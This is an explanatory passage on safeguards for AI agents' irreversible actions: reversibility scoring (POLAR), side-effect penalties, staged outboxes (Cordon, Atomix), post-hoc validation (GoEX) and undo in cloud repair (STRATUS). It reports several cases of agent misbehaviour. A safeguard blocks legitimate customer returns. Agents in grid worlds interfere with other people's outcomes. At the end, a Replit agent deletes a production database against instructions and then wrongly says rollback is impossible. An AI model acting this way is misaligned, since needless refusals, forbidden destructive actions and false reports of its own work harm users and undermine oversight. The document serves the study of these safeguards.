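Here w is the list writer's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number from 0 to 1 that represents costs such as a cancellation fee. The plan's score is the lowest score among its steps. The program blocks the call if it finds no complete plan or if the score is below 0.80.

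Suppose the confidence in cancelling the room is 0.95. If a fee of 50 counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the agent may book. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the agent may not book. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how bad a fee of 50 is, a decision that undo was meant to postpone.

The researchers tested the program on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared an unprotected agent with *POLAR* and two other safeguards on six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safeguard. The benchmark scores task completion from 0 to 1.

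*POLAR* raised the average reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped most with weaker models at the airline, where Qwen3-8B rose from 0.351 to 0.462 but the two strongest models did worse. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program often blocked returns and exchanges there because they affect outsiders, although a customer may be entitled to return a parcel.

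Even the gains may have little to do with the search for inverses. In another test at the airline, the researchers let the program use only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the program refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series. A weak model that makes many wrong changes may do better when it makes fewer. The researchers don't claim that *POLAR* prevents harm, because nobody checked which of the blocked calls would have been harmful. They also leave open whether it is any better than a crude blocker.

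An inverse on the list may also fail in practice. The program doesn't simulate the state after the call or test the recovery plan. For example, the listed cancellation might need a confirmation code that the hotel never sent, and the score would be the same.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions in real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

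This is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, but their figure counts tools, while Anthropic's counts calls. An agent may read and edit files hundreds of times for every email it sends. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where reading and editing files is common. The sample also covers only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude had each call and its context but not the customer's wider system, so it couldn't always distinguish real payments from tests.

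A small share of actions can still cause a large share of the harm. About 0.8% of calls are irreversible, which is one for every 124 reversible calls. If mistakes are equally likely in every call, the irreversible calls cause half of all the harm when their average mistake is 124 times as harmful as the average reversible one. If a reversible mistake, such as a bad file edit, takes a minute to fix, an irreversible mistake only has to do as much harm as about two hours of lost work. Losing a customer easily does more harm than that. Anthropic makes the general point that a single error in a rare, risky action can have significant consequences.

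The share of runs that contain an irreversible call is also higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible, independently of one another, a run of 100 calls would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The true figure is probably lower because real calls aren't independent, and a run that sends one email often sends several. Even so, a rate of 0.8% per call doesn't mean that hardly any of a company's agent tasks need attention.

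A count of calls also doesn't measure how many people or records each call affects. One call can email a single guest or all 80, or delete a single customer record or 40.

### Reversible does not mean harmless

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, ran into the problem of size some years earlier. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to discourage an agent from damaging its surroundings without listing everything it must leave alone. The need for such a list also makes footprints hard to write. Penalising the agent if it can no longer return to an earlier state is a simple solution, but the penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, because either makes the earlier state unreachable. *POLAR*'s rule of taking the weakest step has the same flaw,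 since the score is 0 whether the agent sends one email to an outsider or a thousand.

Krakovna and colleagues instead compare all the states that the agent can still reach with those it could have reached otherwise. Let s be the current state, s′ the state to compare it with, and S the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The penalty, called relative reachability, is:

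```
d(s, s′) = (1 / |S|) × sum over all x in S of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)
```

In words, it is the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach.

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. After the agent breaks one, that vase stays broken, so only two states remain reachable and the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, only one remains and the penalty is 0.75. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty therefore grows more slowly than the damage, and for a hundred broken vases it is just under twice the penalty for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care more about, and people would have to supply those weights.

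Tests of relative reachability used small simulated grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return therefore treated both routes alike, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, which also accounts for how much an irreversible action closes off, it took the longer route.

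An irreversible action may also be what the user wants. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore subtract the penalty from the agent's reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions, so that a valuable result can outweigh it. Similarly, the company can't take back the 80 invitations, but it needs guests for the conference.

The penalty also depends on which state is used for comparison. If that is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from making irreversible changes. In another of the simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would have been irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt, although this did nothing for its own task. An agent makes the same mistake if it restores a saved copy over a colleague's later edits.

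One can instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as Korth and colleagues do for compensating transactions. This avoids the sushi problem but can cause another. In a third test world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. Under some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and by following the delayed effects of both choices.

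The reverse error, treating every reversible action as harmless, is more likely in an office. The simplest version of relative reachability gives no penalty for a change that the agent can reverse. Deleting the 40 customers would incur no penalty as long as the agent could restore them from the bin, even on a day when a salesperson needs their phone numbers. A refined version reduces R for each step needed to reach a state, so a slow recovery is penalized more than a quick one. But it counts only the recovery steps, so the penalty doesn't include an order that the salesperson loses in the meantime.

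## Holding external effects back until the task is checked

With staging, the harness records each intended external effect in a queue and holds it there until the task commits. If the 80 invitations had still been in such a queue when the agent found the note about the speaker, the company could have deleted them, and no guest would have heard of the conference.

If somebody cancels a staged invitation, it never has an effect, so staging isn't strictly a form of undo. Until the release, the guests' knowledge doesn't change, so s(ℓ, t) = s(ℓ, 0) at every moment. A declared footprint gives the same guarantee only if somebody decides before the run that the agent may not write to the guests. With staging, that decision can wait until the agent has finished and the company can see all the staged messages.

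### The output commit problem

Engineers building crash recovery for groups of communicating programs faced this problem in the 1980s. Each program saves checkpoints and restarts from one of them after a crash. If it sent a message after that checkpoint, the receiver has to roll back too. Otherwise the receiver's state would include a message that, according to the sender's state, was never sent. One rollback can force another, sometimes until the programs are back at the start of the computation.

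This uses a lot of resources, but it works as long as every program can return to an earlier state. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) therefore treats everything outside the system as one special process that can't roll back. This creates the output commit problem: before the system sends output to this process, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later.

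The usual solution is to keep a log. Between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, a program always does the same thing from the same starting point. If the system has saved a checkpoint and all the later unpredictable events, it can replay the program to exactly the state it was in. The system therefore saves those events before it releases the program's output, which delays the output. It also saves input from outside before the program uses it, because that input may not be available again.

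For an agent, the unpredictable events include the text that the model generates. In Zheng and colleagues' double-payment example, if the harness had saved that text before the crash and replayed it afterward, the second request would have carried the same reference number as the first.

But crash recovery assumes that the program was doing the right thing when it stopped. If an agent has booked the wrong hall, replaying the run exactly would book the wrong hall again. The company wants to discard part of the run and do something different, so the output has to wait until nobody will want to discard it, which in practice means until the agent has finished and somebody has checked the result. An agent's task can take hours, so this wait can be much longer than the fraction of a second it takes to save a log entry.

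### How transactional memory handles output

Transactional memory applies database transactions to the memory that several threads of one program share. A thread runs a block of code without taking locks and keeps a private log of what it reads and writes. At the end, the system checks whether another thread has changed any of the values the first thread read. If none have changed, all the first thread's writes take effect together. Otherwise, the system discards them and runs the block again.

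Because a block may run several times, it must not do anything irrevocable. *Composable Memory Transactions* (Harris, Marlow and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a block that launches missiles if n is greater than k. A second run might launch a second salvo. The block might also launch missiles when it shouldn't. Suppose n is 5 and k is 7, and another thread changes them to 1 and 3. If the block reads n before the change and k after it, it compares 5 with 3 and launches, although n was never greater than k. The check at the end of the block would find the inconsistency only after the launch.

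Harris and colleagues solve this by barring input and output from transactions. They use Haskell, a programming language in which every action has a type, and give changes to transactional memory a different type from actions that affect the outside world. The compiler therefore rejects any program that tries to perform an outside action, such as launching missiles, inside a transaction. The transaction can still compute whether to launch, and the program can act on the result after the commit.

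Other designs let a transaction become irrevocable, after which the system never aborts it. The transaction can then send output and read replies as usual. If it conflicts with another transaction, the other one must wait or abort, so most of these systems allow only one irrevocable transaction at a time. *Design choices for language-based transactions* (Harris, 2003) mentions the simplest version, which stops all other threads while the irrevocable transaction runs.

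An irrevocable transaction is safe from rollbacks that other threads would cause. This doesn't help a company that wants to undo its agent's own mistake, such as booking the wrong hall. Like a saga that has passed its pivot, an irrevocable transaction can no longer be rolled back.

Harris preferred to have the libraries that handle output buffer it until the transaction is ready to commit. The system then checks whether every library can carry out its part. If they all can, they release their output, and otherwise they discard it. The libraries also keep any input they have read so that a second run can read it again. Harris considered it risky to perform an outside action immediately and compensate for it later, because other programs may see the state in between.

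Many companies use a simple kind of staging called a transactional outbox. When a shop's program records an order, it also writes the customer's email to a database table in the same transaction, and a separate program sends the emails in that table. If the transaction aborts, the database discards both the order and the email. If the sending program crashes after sending an email but before marking it as sent, it may send the email twice, so this method also needs idempotency keys.

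### How Cordon checks a whole task

*Cordon* extends the outbox from single database transactions to everything an agent does in a task. In its main example, a company asks an agent to find the cause of an outage. The agent reads log files that happen to contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each call is reasonable by itself, but information from a file with a secret in it is about to leave the company's systems. Cordon handles the task as follows:

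1. It intercepts each tool call just before the call runs and adds it to the task's transaction. If a tool can't describe what it affects, Cordon rejects the call or records that the call is outside its protection.
2. It makes local changes, such as the note, in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent finds the note there when it reads the folder again, but other programs don't.
3. It puts the Slack message in an outbox, together with its destination, the approvals it needs and an idempotency key.
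4. It records which results the agent used to produce which others. Here the record leads from the logs to the summary and from the summary to the message.
5. When the task is ready to commit, it validates all of this together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to a destination without permission to receive it. Another forbids sensitive local changes that are based on untrusted input.
6. If the task passes, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do, moves the local changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. If the task fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

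If the computer crashes during the last step, Cordon uses the list to complete or reverse the local changes. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it records the available information and leaves the case for later review or compensation.

While a message is in the outbox, the premises for undo are easy to meet. The company can delete the entry without anyone's help (premise 2) at any time before release (premise 3). Nobody outside has seen the message, so nobody has acted on it (premise 4), and deleting it destroys no one's work (premise 5). The database in the earlier example protected its uncommitted values in much the same way.

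Premise 1 is harder to satisfy, because Cordon can hold back only the effects that pass through it. By default, commands run without network access. If a tool needs the network, a proxy limits it to approved hosts and records the traffic. But this traffic seems to leave while the command is running, before Cordon has validated the task.

The rule about secrets may also hold back harmless messages. Cordon treats a summary of the logs as derived from a secret even if the summary no longer contains the key. This catches secrets that an agent has reworded or encoded, which a filter searching for the key would miss. But a summary that says only "the payment server ran out of memory" is also derived from the logs, so it would need permission too.

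### Cordon's test results

Cordon's developers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. They tested Cordon on these workflows using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45, while Cordon stopped every one before the commit.

For comparison, the developers wrote adapters modelled on existing defences, including prompt filters, sandbox rules and monitors that examine a run afterwards. These stopped 14 of the 45 and missed 26. In the other five, they detected the harm only after it had happened.

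One of the workflows shows the benefit of checking staged changes together. A cleanup command deletes a large number of files in a folder the agent is allowed to use. A sandbox accepts the command because the folder is permitted. Cordon runs the command on the shadow copy, counts the deletions, and discards them because they exceed a limit. A similar check could have caught the deletion of the 40 customers, but only if the limit had been below 40 and the deletions in the outside firm's database had also gone through the outbox.

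The developers designed the system, its rules and the tests, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon enforces its own rules. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because each of the nine adapters faced only the five workflows in its own category, and 14 is their combined total. A company that ran several of these defences together might stop more.

An effect that Cordon stops can still happen later if somebody approves it. In one series of runs, the developers approved all 45 permission requests, and the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55. In another series, they rejected risky transactions, and the average fell to 23.64 seconds because many runs ended early.

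Cordon doesn't seem to make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test *POLAR*, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It also completed all of the selected command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, both with and without Cordon.

The developers also tested local rollback on five scripted failures, with 15 trials in total. Cordon restored the workspace and let the agent's work continue every time. Two of Git's standard commands for discarding changes left a median of 73 differences, because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the work couldn't continue in any trial. When the developers also removed the untracked files, 12 of the 15 trials succeeded, but Git didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds because it only discards the shadow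 copy. But the full cycle of failure, rollback and continuation took about 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git, because Cordon does more work beforehand.

### Atomix: holding back only what can't be reversed

A hotel can't confirm a reservation that is still in an outbox. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore divide effects into classes and hold back only some of them:

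| Class | Example | During the task | If the task commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversible, perhaps at a cost | hotel reservation | happens at once, and the agent gets the real reply | stays | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| bufferable | local file write | waits, and the agent gets a placeholder | happens now | Atomix discards it |
| irreversible | email, bank transfer | waits, and the agent gets a placeholder | happens now | Atomix discards it |

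In an example of Atomix, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings take effect immediately, but Atomix holds the email. If one of the bookings fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and deletes the unsent email. It works like a saga for effects that have a compensating action and like an outbox for those that don't.

Before a transaction can commit, the program that coordinates the agents must seal it, which it does once all the transaction's calls have returned or been cancelled. After that, the transaction can't add any reads or effects, and if a tool produces one anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction. Sealing completes the footprint, which is Atomix's record of everything the transaction has read or would change.

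It then has to find out whether earlier work could still affect any of those things. Atomix gives all work numbers, called epochs, that put it in order. For each resource r, such as the record of the conference venue, it also keeps a number called a frontier. The coordinating program may raise the frontier to e only when every transaction that uses r and has a number below e has either committed or aborted. Let R(T) be the recorded footprint of transaction T, and let e(T) be the highest epoch among its reads and effects. The commit rule is:

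```
T may commit only if  frontier(r) ≥ e(T)  for every r in R(T)
```

The coordinating program ensures that earlier transactions finish first, but a transaction may still have read a value that one of them later changed. Atomix therefore gives each resource a version number that goes up with every committed change. If a transaction has read a version that is no longer current, Atomix aborts it and lets the agent try again.

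Suppose two agents are working on the conference, and the company's records say that it will be in Hall A. Agent 1, with epoch 5, is moving the conference to Hall B. Agent 2, with epoch 7, is writing the invitations. Both have read version 1 of the venue record.

| Event | Frontier of the venue record | Version | Agent 2's invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 2 finishes first | 5 | 1 | wait, because 5 is less than 7 |
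| agent 1 commits the move to Hall B | 5 | 2 | still wait |
| the coordinating program raises the frontier | 7 | 2 | pass the frontier test, but are based on version 1 |
| Atomix aborts agent 2's transaction | 7 | 2 | Atomix deletes them |

Agent 2 then starts again from version 2 and writes invitations to Hall B. If it had sent the first set immediately, 80 guests would have received the wrong address and then a correction.

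None of this checks whether the invitations make sense. For that, Atomix lets the company attach a program that examines the sealed transaction and can veto the commit. Mohammadi and colleagues tested 22 transactions with invalid results. Atomix committed all 22 without such a program and none with one.

### Atomix's test results

To test recovery from faults, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 serve the simulated shop customers in τ-bench while their test program made tool calls go wrong at random. Some calls failed before doing anything. Others took effect, but the reply got lost. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate effects or unfinished compensations. Each figure is based on 30 tasks:

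| Method | 10% of calls with faults | 30% of calls with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 63% | 53% |
| compensating actions | 37% | 7% |
| no protection | 27% | 0% |

Four other methods scored between 3% and 7% at the higher fault rate. Atomix is far ahead of most alternatives, but it leads checkpoint replay by only one task, 17 to 16. In a larger comparison, with 114 trials per method and a 10% fault rate, Atomix scored 58.8% and checkpoint replay 53.5%, a difference that could still be due to chance.

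Atomix outperforms an unprotected agent largely because it handles lost replies better. When lost replies were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks and the unprotected agent in 30%. When duplicate deliveries were the only fault, the unprotected agent scored 73% and Atomix 67%. The fault rates in these tests are much higher than a company should expect in practice. The researchers also wrote their own simple versions of all the competing methods, so commercial products might do better.

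Replay did much worse in a test with emails. The researchers aborted 500 transactions that contained an email, 100 for each of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated data. A good system should send none of these emails:

| Method | Emails sent from the 500 aborted transactions |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| try, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| locks, a log and a separate gate for emails | 0 |
| restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
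| compensating actions | 400 |
| no protection | 500 |

Every method sent all 500 emails from a matching set of valid transactions, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Replay failed after tool failures and timeouts because the repeated run sent the email again. Compensating actions worked only when the transaction was vetoed before the commit, since no later action can unsend an email.

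The result of zero is expected, because Atomix doesn't call the email tool until the transaction commits. The test confirms that the program works as designed, provided somebody has classified the email tool correctly. Two older methods did just as well once the researchers had adapted them to email. Mohammadi and colleagues say Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 50 and 30 for the other two.

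In a combined test, four agents changed two orders and sent confirmations, with faults in 30% of cases. Atomix finished 65% of runs without any error, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay. Three other methods scored 62% or 63%, so Atomix isn't the only way to get a similar result. One of them locked the whole workflow, which made agents wait about 96 milliseconds per run, and another had to reject conflicting changes.

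### When the agent needs a real reply

When Atomix holds an email, it returns a placeholder that confirms only that the email is in the queue. This is enough if the agent's next step is to write another invitation, but not if that step depends on the recipient's reply.

The conference agent has to know whether the hall is free before it can do anything else, so it can't wait until the end of the task to reserve it. Atomix would let the reservation through immediately. The company would then depend on a compensating action again, which would leave behind the same effects as in the saga.

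The deposit of 1,200 can cause a deadlock. Suppose the hotel confirms the booking only after it has received the deposit, and the company's final check requires a confirmed booking. Because the transfer is held until the check passes, the hotel can't confirm the booking and the check can't pass. Somebody has to release the deposit before the check or drop the requirement for a confirmed booking.

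The agent also needs to know how many guests are coming before it orders lunch, but guests can't reply to an invitation that is still in an outbox. Ordering 80 lunches on a guess wastes money if only 45 people come.

In general, an agent can hold back an external effect until the task is complete only if no later step depends on the reply to it. An agent that writes a newsletter and sends it to 5,000 subscribers can hold back every email, but one that negotiates a price by email can hold back little more than its last message, because each offer depends on the reply to the previous one.

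The company can divide the task into parts and check each part before committing it. The agent would book the hall and pay the deposit in the first part, invite the guests in the second and order lunch in the third. This is better than sending everything unchecked, but the parts now form a saga. If the caterer cancels in the third part, the guests will already have received their invitations.

Even when no later step needs the reply, a placeholder can lead to false records. Suppose the agent puts the transfer in the outbox and enters the deposit as paid in the company's budget. The task passes the check and commits, but the bank then refuses the transfer. Cordon handles local changes and external releases separately, so the budget can show a payment that never happened. The agent should record the deposit as "requested" and change the entry only after the bank confirms the transfer.

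### The cost of waiting

Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of output commit partly by how long a message waits before its release. Atomix adds very little processing time, 7.7 microseconds per step compared with 0.8 without transactions, but these figures exclude the time an effect waits for the rest of the task. If the agent writes an invitation ten minutes into a one-hour run, and somebody checks the result two hours after the run ends, the invitation goes out 2 hours and 50 minutes late.

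That delay hardly matters for a conference next month, but it matters more in Cordon's own example, where the Slack message is for the engineers on call during an outage. If the message waits until the agent finishes investigating and writes its note, the engineers lose time they could have spent fixing the problem. The company might let a short warning through at once and hold back only the detailed summary, which is more likely to contain a secret.

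A held message can also become outdated. Atomix's version numbers show when other agents have changed something through Atomix. But if a colleague phones the hotel and switches to Hall B without updating the records, no version number changes, and the old invitations go out. The longer a message waits, the more likely such a change becomes.

One slow agent can also delay others. If agent 1 in the earlier example hangs before it has committed or aborted, the frontier of the venue record stays at 5 and agent 2's invitations can't be sent. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran a test in which nobody raised the frontier, all 200 transactions waited. A time limit that aborts the stuck agent solves this, and agents that use other resources can continue in the meantime.

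### Several releases can't succeed or fail together

When the conference task passes its check, the outbox may contain a bank transfer and 80 emails. Atomix commits the transaction as one unit, but it must release these effects one at a time. Any release can fail after earlier ones have succeeded.

Atomix sends the held effects in the order the agent requested them. If the invitations go out first and the bank then refuses the transfer, 80 guests have been invited to a conference whose deposit hasn't been paid. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which didn't. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit. Releasing the transfer first would be safer, as with the pivot in a saga.

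Partial commits become more likely as the number of releases grows. If each release independently has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently, the chance that at least one of 81 fails is 1 − 0.999⁸¹, or about 8%. Most of these failures would be minor, such as one guest whose address no longer works. The company can reduce the number of releases by sending one email to all 80 guests, but the mail server may still fail to deliver some copies.

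Harris's libraries could avoid partial commits by voting before any released its output, but ordinary banks and mail servers don't take part in such votes. Mohammadi and colleagues, like Trofimov and Novikov, conclude that no software placed above the tools can make up for this.

Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon and Atomix can't take it back either. If the company discovers a minute later that all 80 invitations give the wrong date, it has to send 80 corrections.

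## Noticing a mistake while it can still be undone

Limiting an agent's effects in advance works even if nobody notices a mistake, but undoing them requires a person, a program or the agent itself to detect the mistake and start the recovery.

Detection time is the time between an effect and the moment somebody notices that it was a mistake. Let d be the detection time, r the time that recovery takes, and W the undo window. The undo works only if:

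```
d + r ≤ W
```

For the deleted customers, W is the 30 days that records stay in the bin. If a salesperson notices on day 10 that a customer is missing, the company has 20 days to go through the 40 records and restore the real ones. If nobody notices until day 40, the records left the bin ten days earlier and can no longer be restored from it.

Suppose each real customer orders twice a year on average, at random times, and the company notices a deletion when that customer next orders. The chance of an order within 30 days is 1 − e^(−2 × 30/365), or about 15%. A 90-day bin would raise it to only 39%. If five of the 40 deleted records were real customers, the chance that at least one of them orders within 30 days is about 56%, and with 20 real customers it is about 96%. The company is therefore more likely to catch a large mistake than a small one. Having somebody check each run as soon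 as it ends would work much better than waiting for an order.

### Judging the result instead of the command

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking the result of an agent's actions, which it calls "post-facto validation", is often easier than approving the actions in advance. People who approve a model's code or commands before they run have to understand them, and code is notoriously hard to understand. Somebody who can't read a request to a hotel's booking system, for example, can still see from the confirmation that the agent has booked the wrong weekend.

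Patil and colleagues don't think isolating the agent is enough. A container keeps a program's work away from the rest of the machine, but users often want the agent to change that machine. Isolation also can't show whether the final state is what the user meant, especially if the instruction was ambiguous.

Two safeguards reduce the risk of acting first and checking later. The user can reverse any action that has an undo. For other actions, "damage confinement" limits the worst outcome to something the user is willing to risk. For example, a user might accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not want the model to have access to their bank.

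The paper's main example shows why the second safeguard is necessary. An assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user can easily see the mistake in the result, but by then it is too late. For email, Patil and colleagues suggest letting the model read messages but not send them, which is a declared footprint.

Reviewers also can't easily judge a result unless they can see what has changed. A hotel booking is easy to see, but a database of several thousand customers looks much the same after an agent deletes 40 of them. The reviewer needs a list of the deletions, which requires a complete record (premise 1).

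Patil and colleagues admit that their preference for checking results rather than commands is "somewhat philosophical". They think it is better to taste a cake than to check the recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. They didn't test whether users judge results more accurately than commands, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

### How GoEX finds an undo

The paper's program, also called GoEX, runs the actions that a model proposes. For web services, it keeps a table that pairs actions with reverse calls. If an action isn't in the table, GoEX has a language model write the reverse call, and later records whether that call worked. The aim is for the model to be wrong at most once per action. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the functions listed there.

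A function's name may not be enough to identify the function that reverses it. A function that deletes Slack messages may take the number of messages as an input, so carelessly undoing one sent message could delete several.

For a database, GoEX lets the user choose between two methods. It can keep the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result, which makes the undo reliable but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change immediately and have the model write an operation that reverses it. Other users can then keep working, but the undo succeeds only if the model wrote the right operation. For files, the user has a similar choice between the version-control system Git and a reversal written by the model.

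GoEX tests these reversals in a container. Copying a whole database would take a lot of computing resources, so the model writes a miniature one with the same structure, and GoEX runs the action and its reversal on that. The same model writes the action, the reversal and the test, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. For example, if the reversal restores the 40 customers but not the links to their invoices, the test will still pass if the miniature database has no invoices.

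The test also doesn't shorten detection time, because GoEX still relies on the user to look at the result. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may arrive late when people supervise little, and that more work may depend on the mistake by then. Premises 4 and 5 become less likely to hold the longer detection takes.

Several later systems follow the same approach. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which saves snapshots of local state and records compensating actions for remote changes. A rollback runs those actions, on the assumption that they exist and succeed. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the security company Rubrik released a commercial "rewind" function for agents' changes in August 2025. There is little research on rollback, and *Always-On Agents* notes that there is even less on undoing external effects.

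*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that also checks results, but before the commit. It collects the lasting changes an action has made within a controlled area and compares them with what the application approved. It is meant to catch cases such as an approved database update that also creates a notification nobody approved. In a test on 206 business tasks, it let every clean run through and stopped every incorrect commit.

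### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

A program can trigger the undo if it has a way to measure whether things have got worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built such a system for cloud services, where agents repair failures without human help. They define the severity μ of a state s as a weighted sum:

```
μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines
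```

In STRATUS, one agent detects a failure and another diagnoses it, and neither may change anything. A third agent carries out a repair of at most 20 commands, which STRATUS treats as a transaction. The repair commits if the system is still running and its severity, μ, is no higher than before. Otherwise, a fourth agent undoes it. The weights used to calculate μ are positive, and μ is infinite if the whole system is down.

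To make this possible, STRATUS keeps a stack of the repair's actions, each with the earlier state of whatever it changed. The undo agent reverses the latest change first, as a database does with its log. Restoring a state is fairly easy in Kubernetes, the platform that STRATUS manages, because users give Kubernetes a description of the state they want and it works towards that state. An undo can therefore resubmit the old description.

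Two examples from the paper show how the rule works:

| Repair | Severity before, during and at the end | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | commit | 9 |
| install a broken version of a program | 15, 24, 30 | undo | 15 |

In the first example, the repair made things worse before it made them better, so a rule that stopped the repair as soon as things got worse would have prevented it from finishing.

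Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible to other agents never rises above its initial value b. Reading doesn't change the severity, a committed repair leaves it the same or lower, and an aborted repair restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. They also assume a limit on the number of commands, which keeps repairs short but isn't needed for the proof.

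STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock, but the lock covers only its own agents. Customers keep using the service, and the original fault may spread even while an agent is only reading logs. For the second assumption, STRATUS blocks any action without a matching undo and turns some deletions into moves to a backup volume. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

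The proof also leaves out what happens during a repair. STRATUS hides unfinished changes from its other agents but, unlike a database, not from anyone else. When the broken program in the second example raises the severity to 30, customers can run into the errors. The undo brings the severity back to 15, but it doesn't recover an order that failed in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures. To find out how much the undo contributes, they also ran versions without it:

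| System | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| the benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab, because without it each new attempt started from the damage left by the last one. It made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed components cleared the fault, a fix that the researchers say may not work in reality. The agent also often noticed its own bad commands and corrected them on the next attempt.

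These benchmarks are small and GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. STRATUS also took 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's own agent. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites only benchmark results for STRATUS. It describes four agent systems for cloud operations as in production use, but every report of that use comes from the operator that built the agent.

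### Harm that raises no alert

STRATUS can react only to harm that its checks measure. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. All its components appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS continued the repair because it checks whether requests succeed as well as whether components are healthy.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong setting or a slowdown that triggers no alert may go undetected. They write that without their no-regression rule, nothing guarantees that the system finds and reverts such side effects. But the rule doesn't guarantee this either. Undoing a failed repair also removes its hidden side effects, but when a repair succeeds, the severity falls and the side effects stay.

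A weighted sum can also hide harm that it does measure. Suppose all the weights are 1, and a system has ten alerts, three broken service agreements and two unhealthy machines, for a severity of 15. A repair reduces the alerts to four but raises the broken agreements to six. The severity falls to 12, so the repair commits even though twice as many agreements are broken.

A conference has no comparable measure. The company could set an alarm to go off if a run deletes more than ten records or exceeds the budget. But a program that only counts emails can't detect that 80 invitations have the wrong date, so a person or another model has to read one and compare it with the booking.

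### An agent that was wrong about its own undo

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted his production database even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. According to his posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that this was wrong and "the rollback did work".

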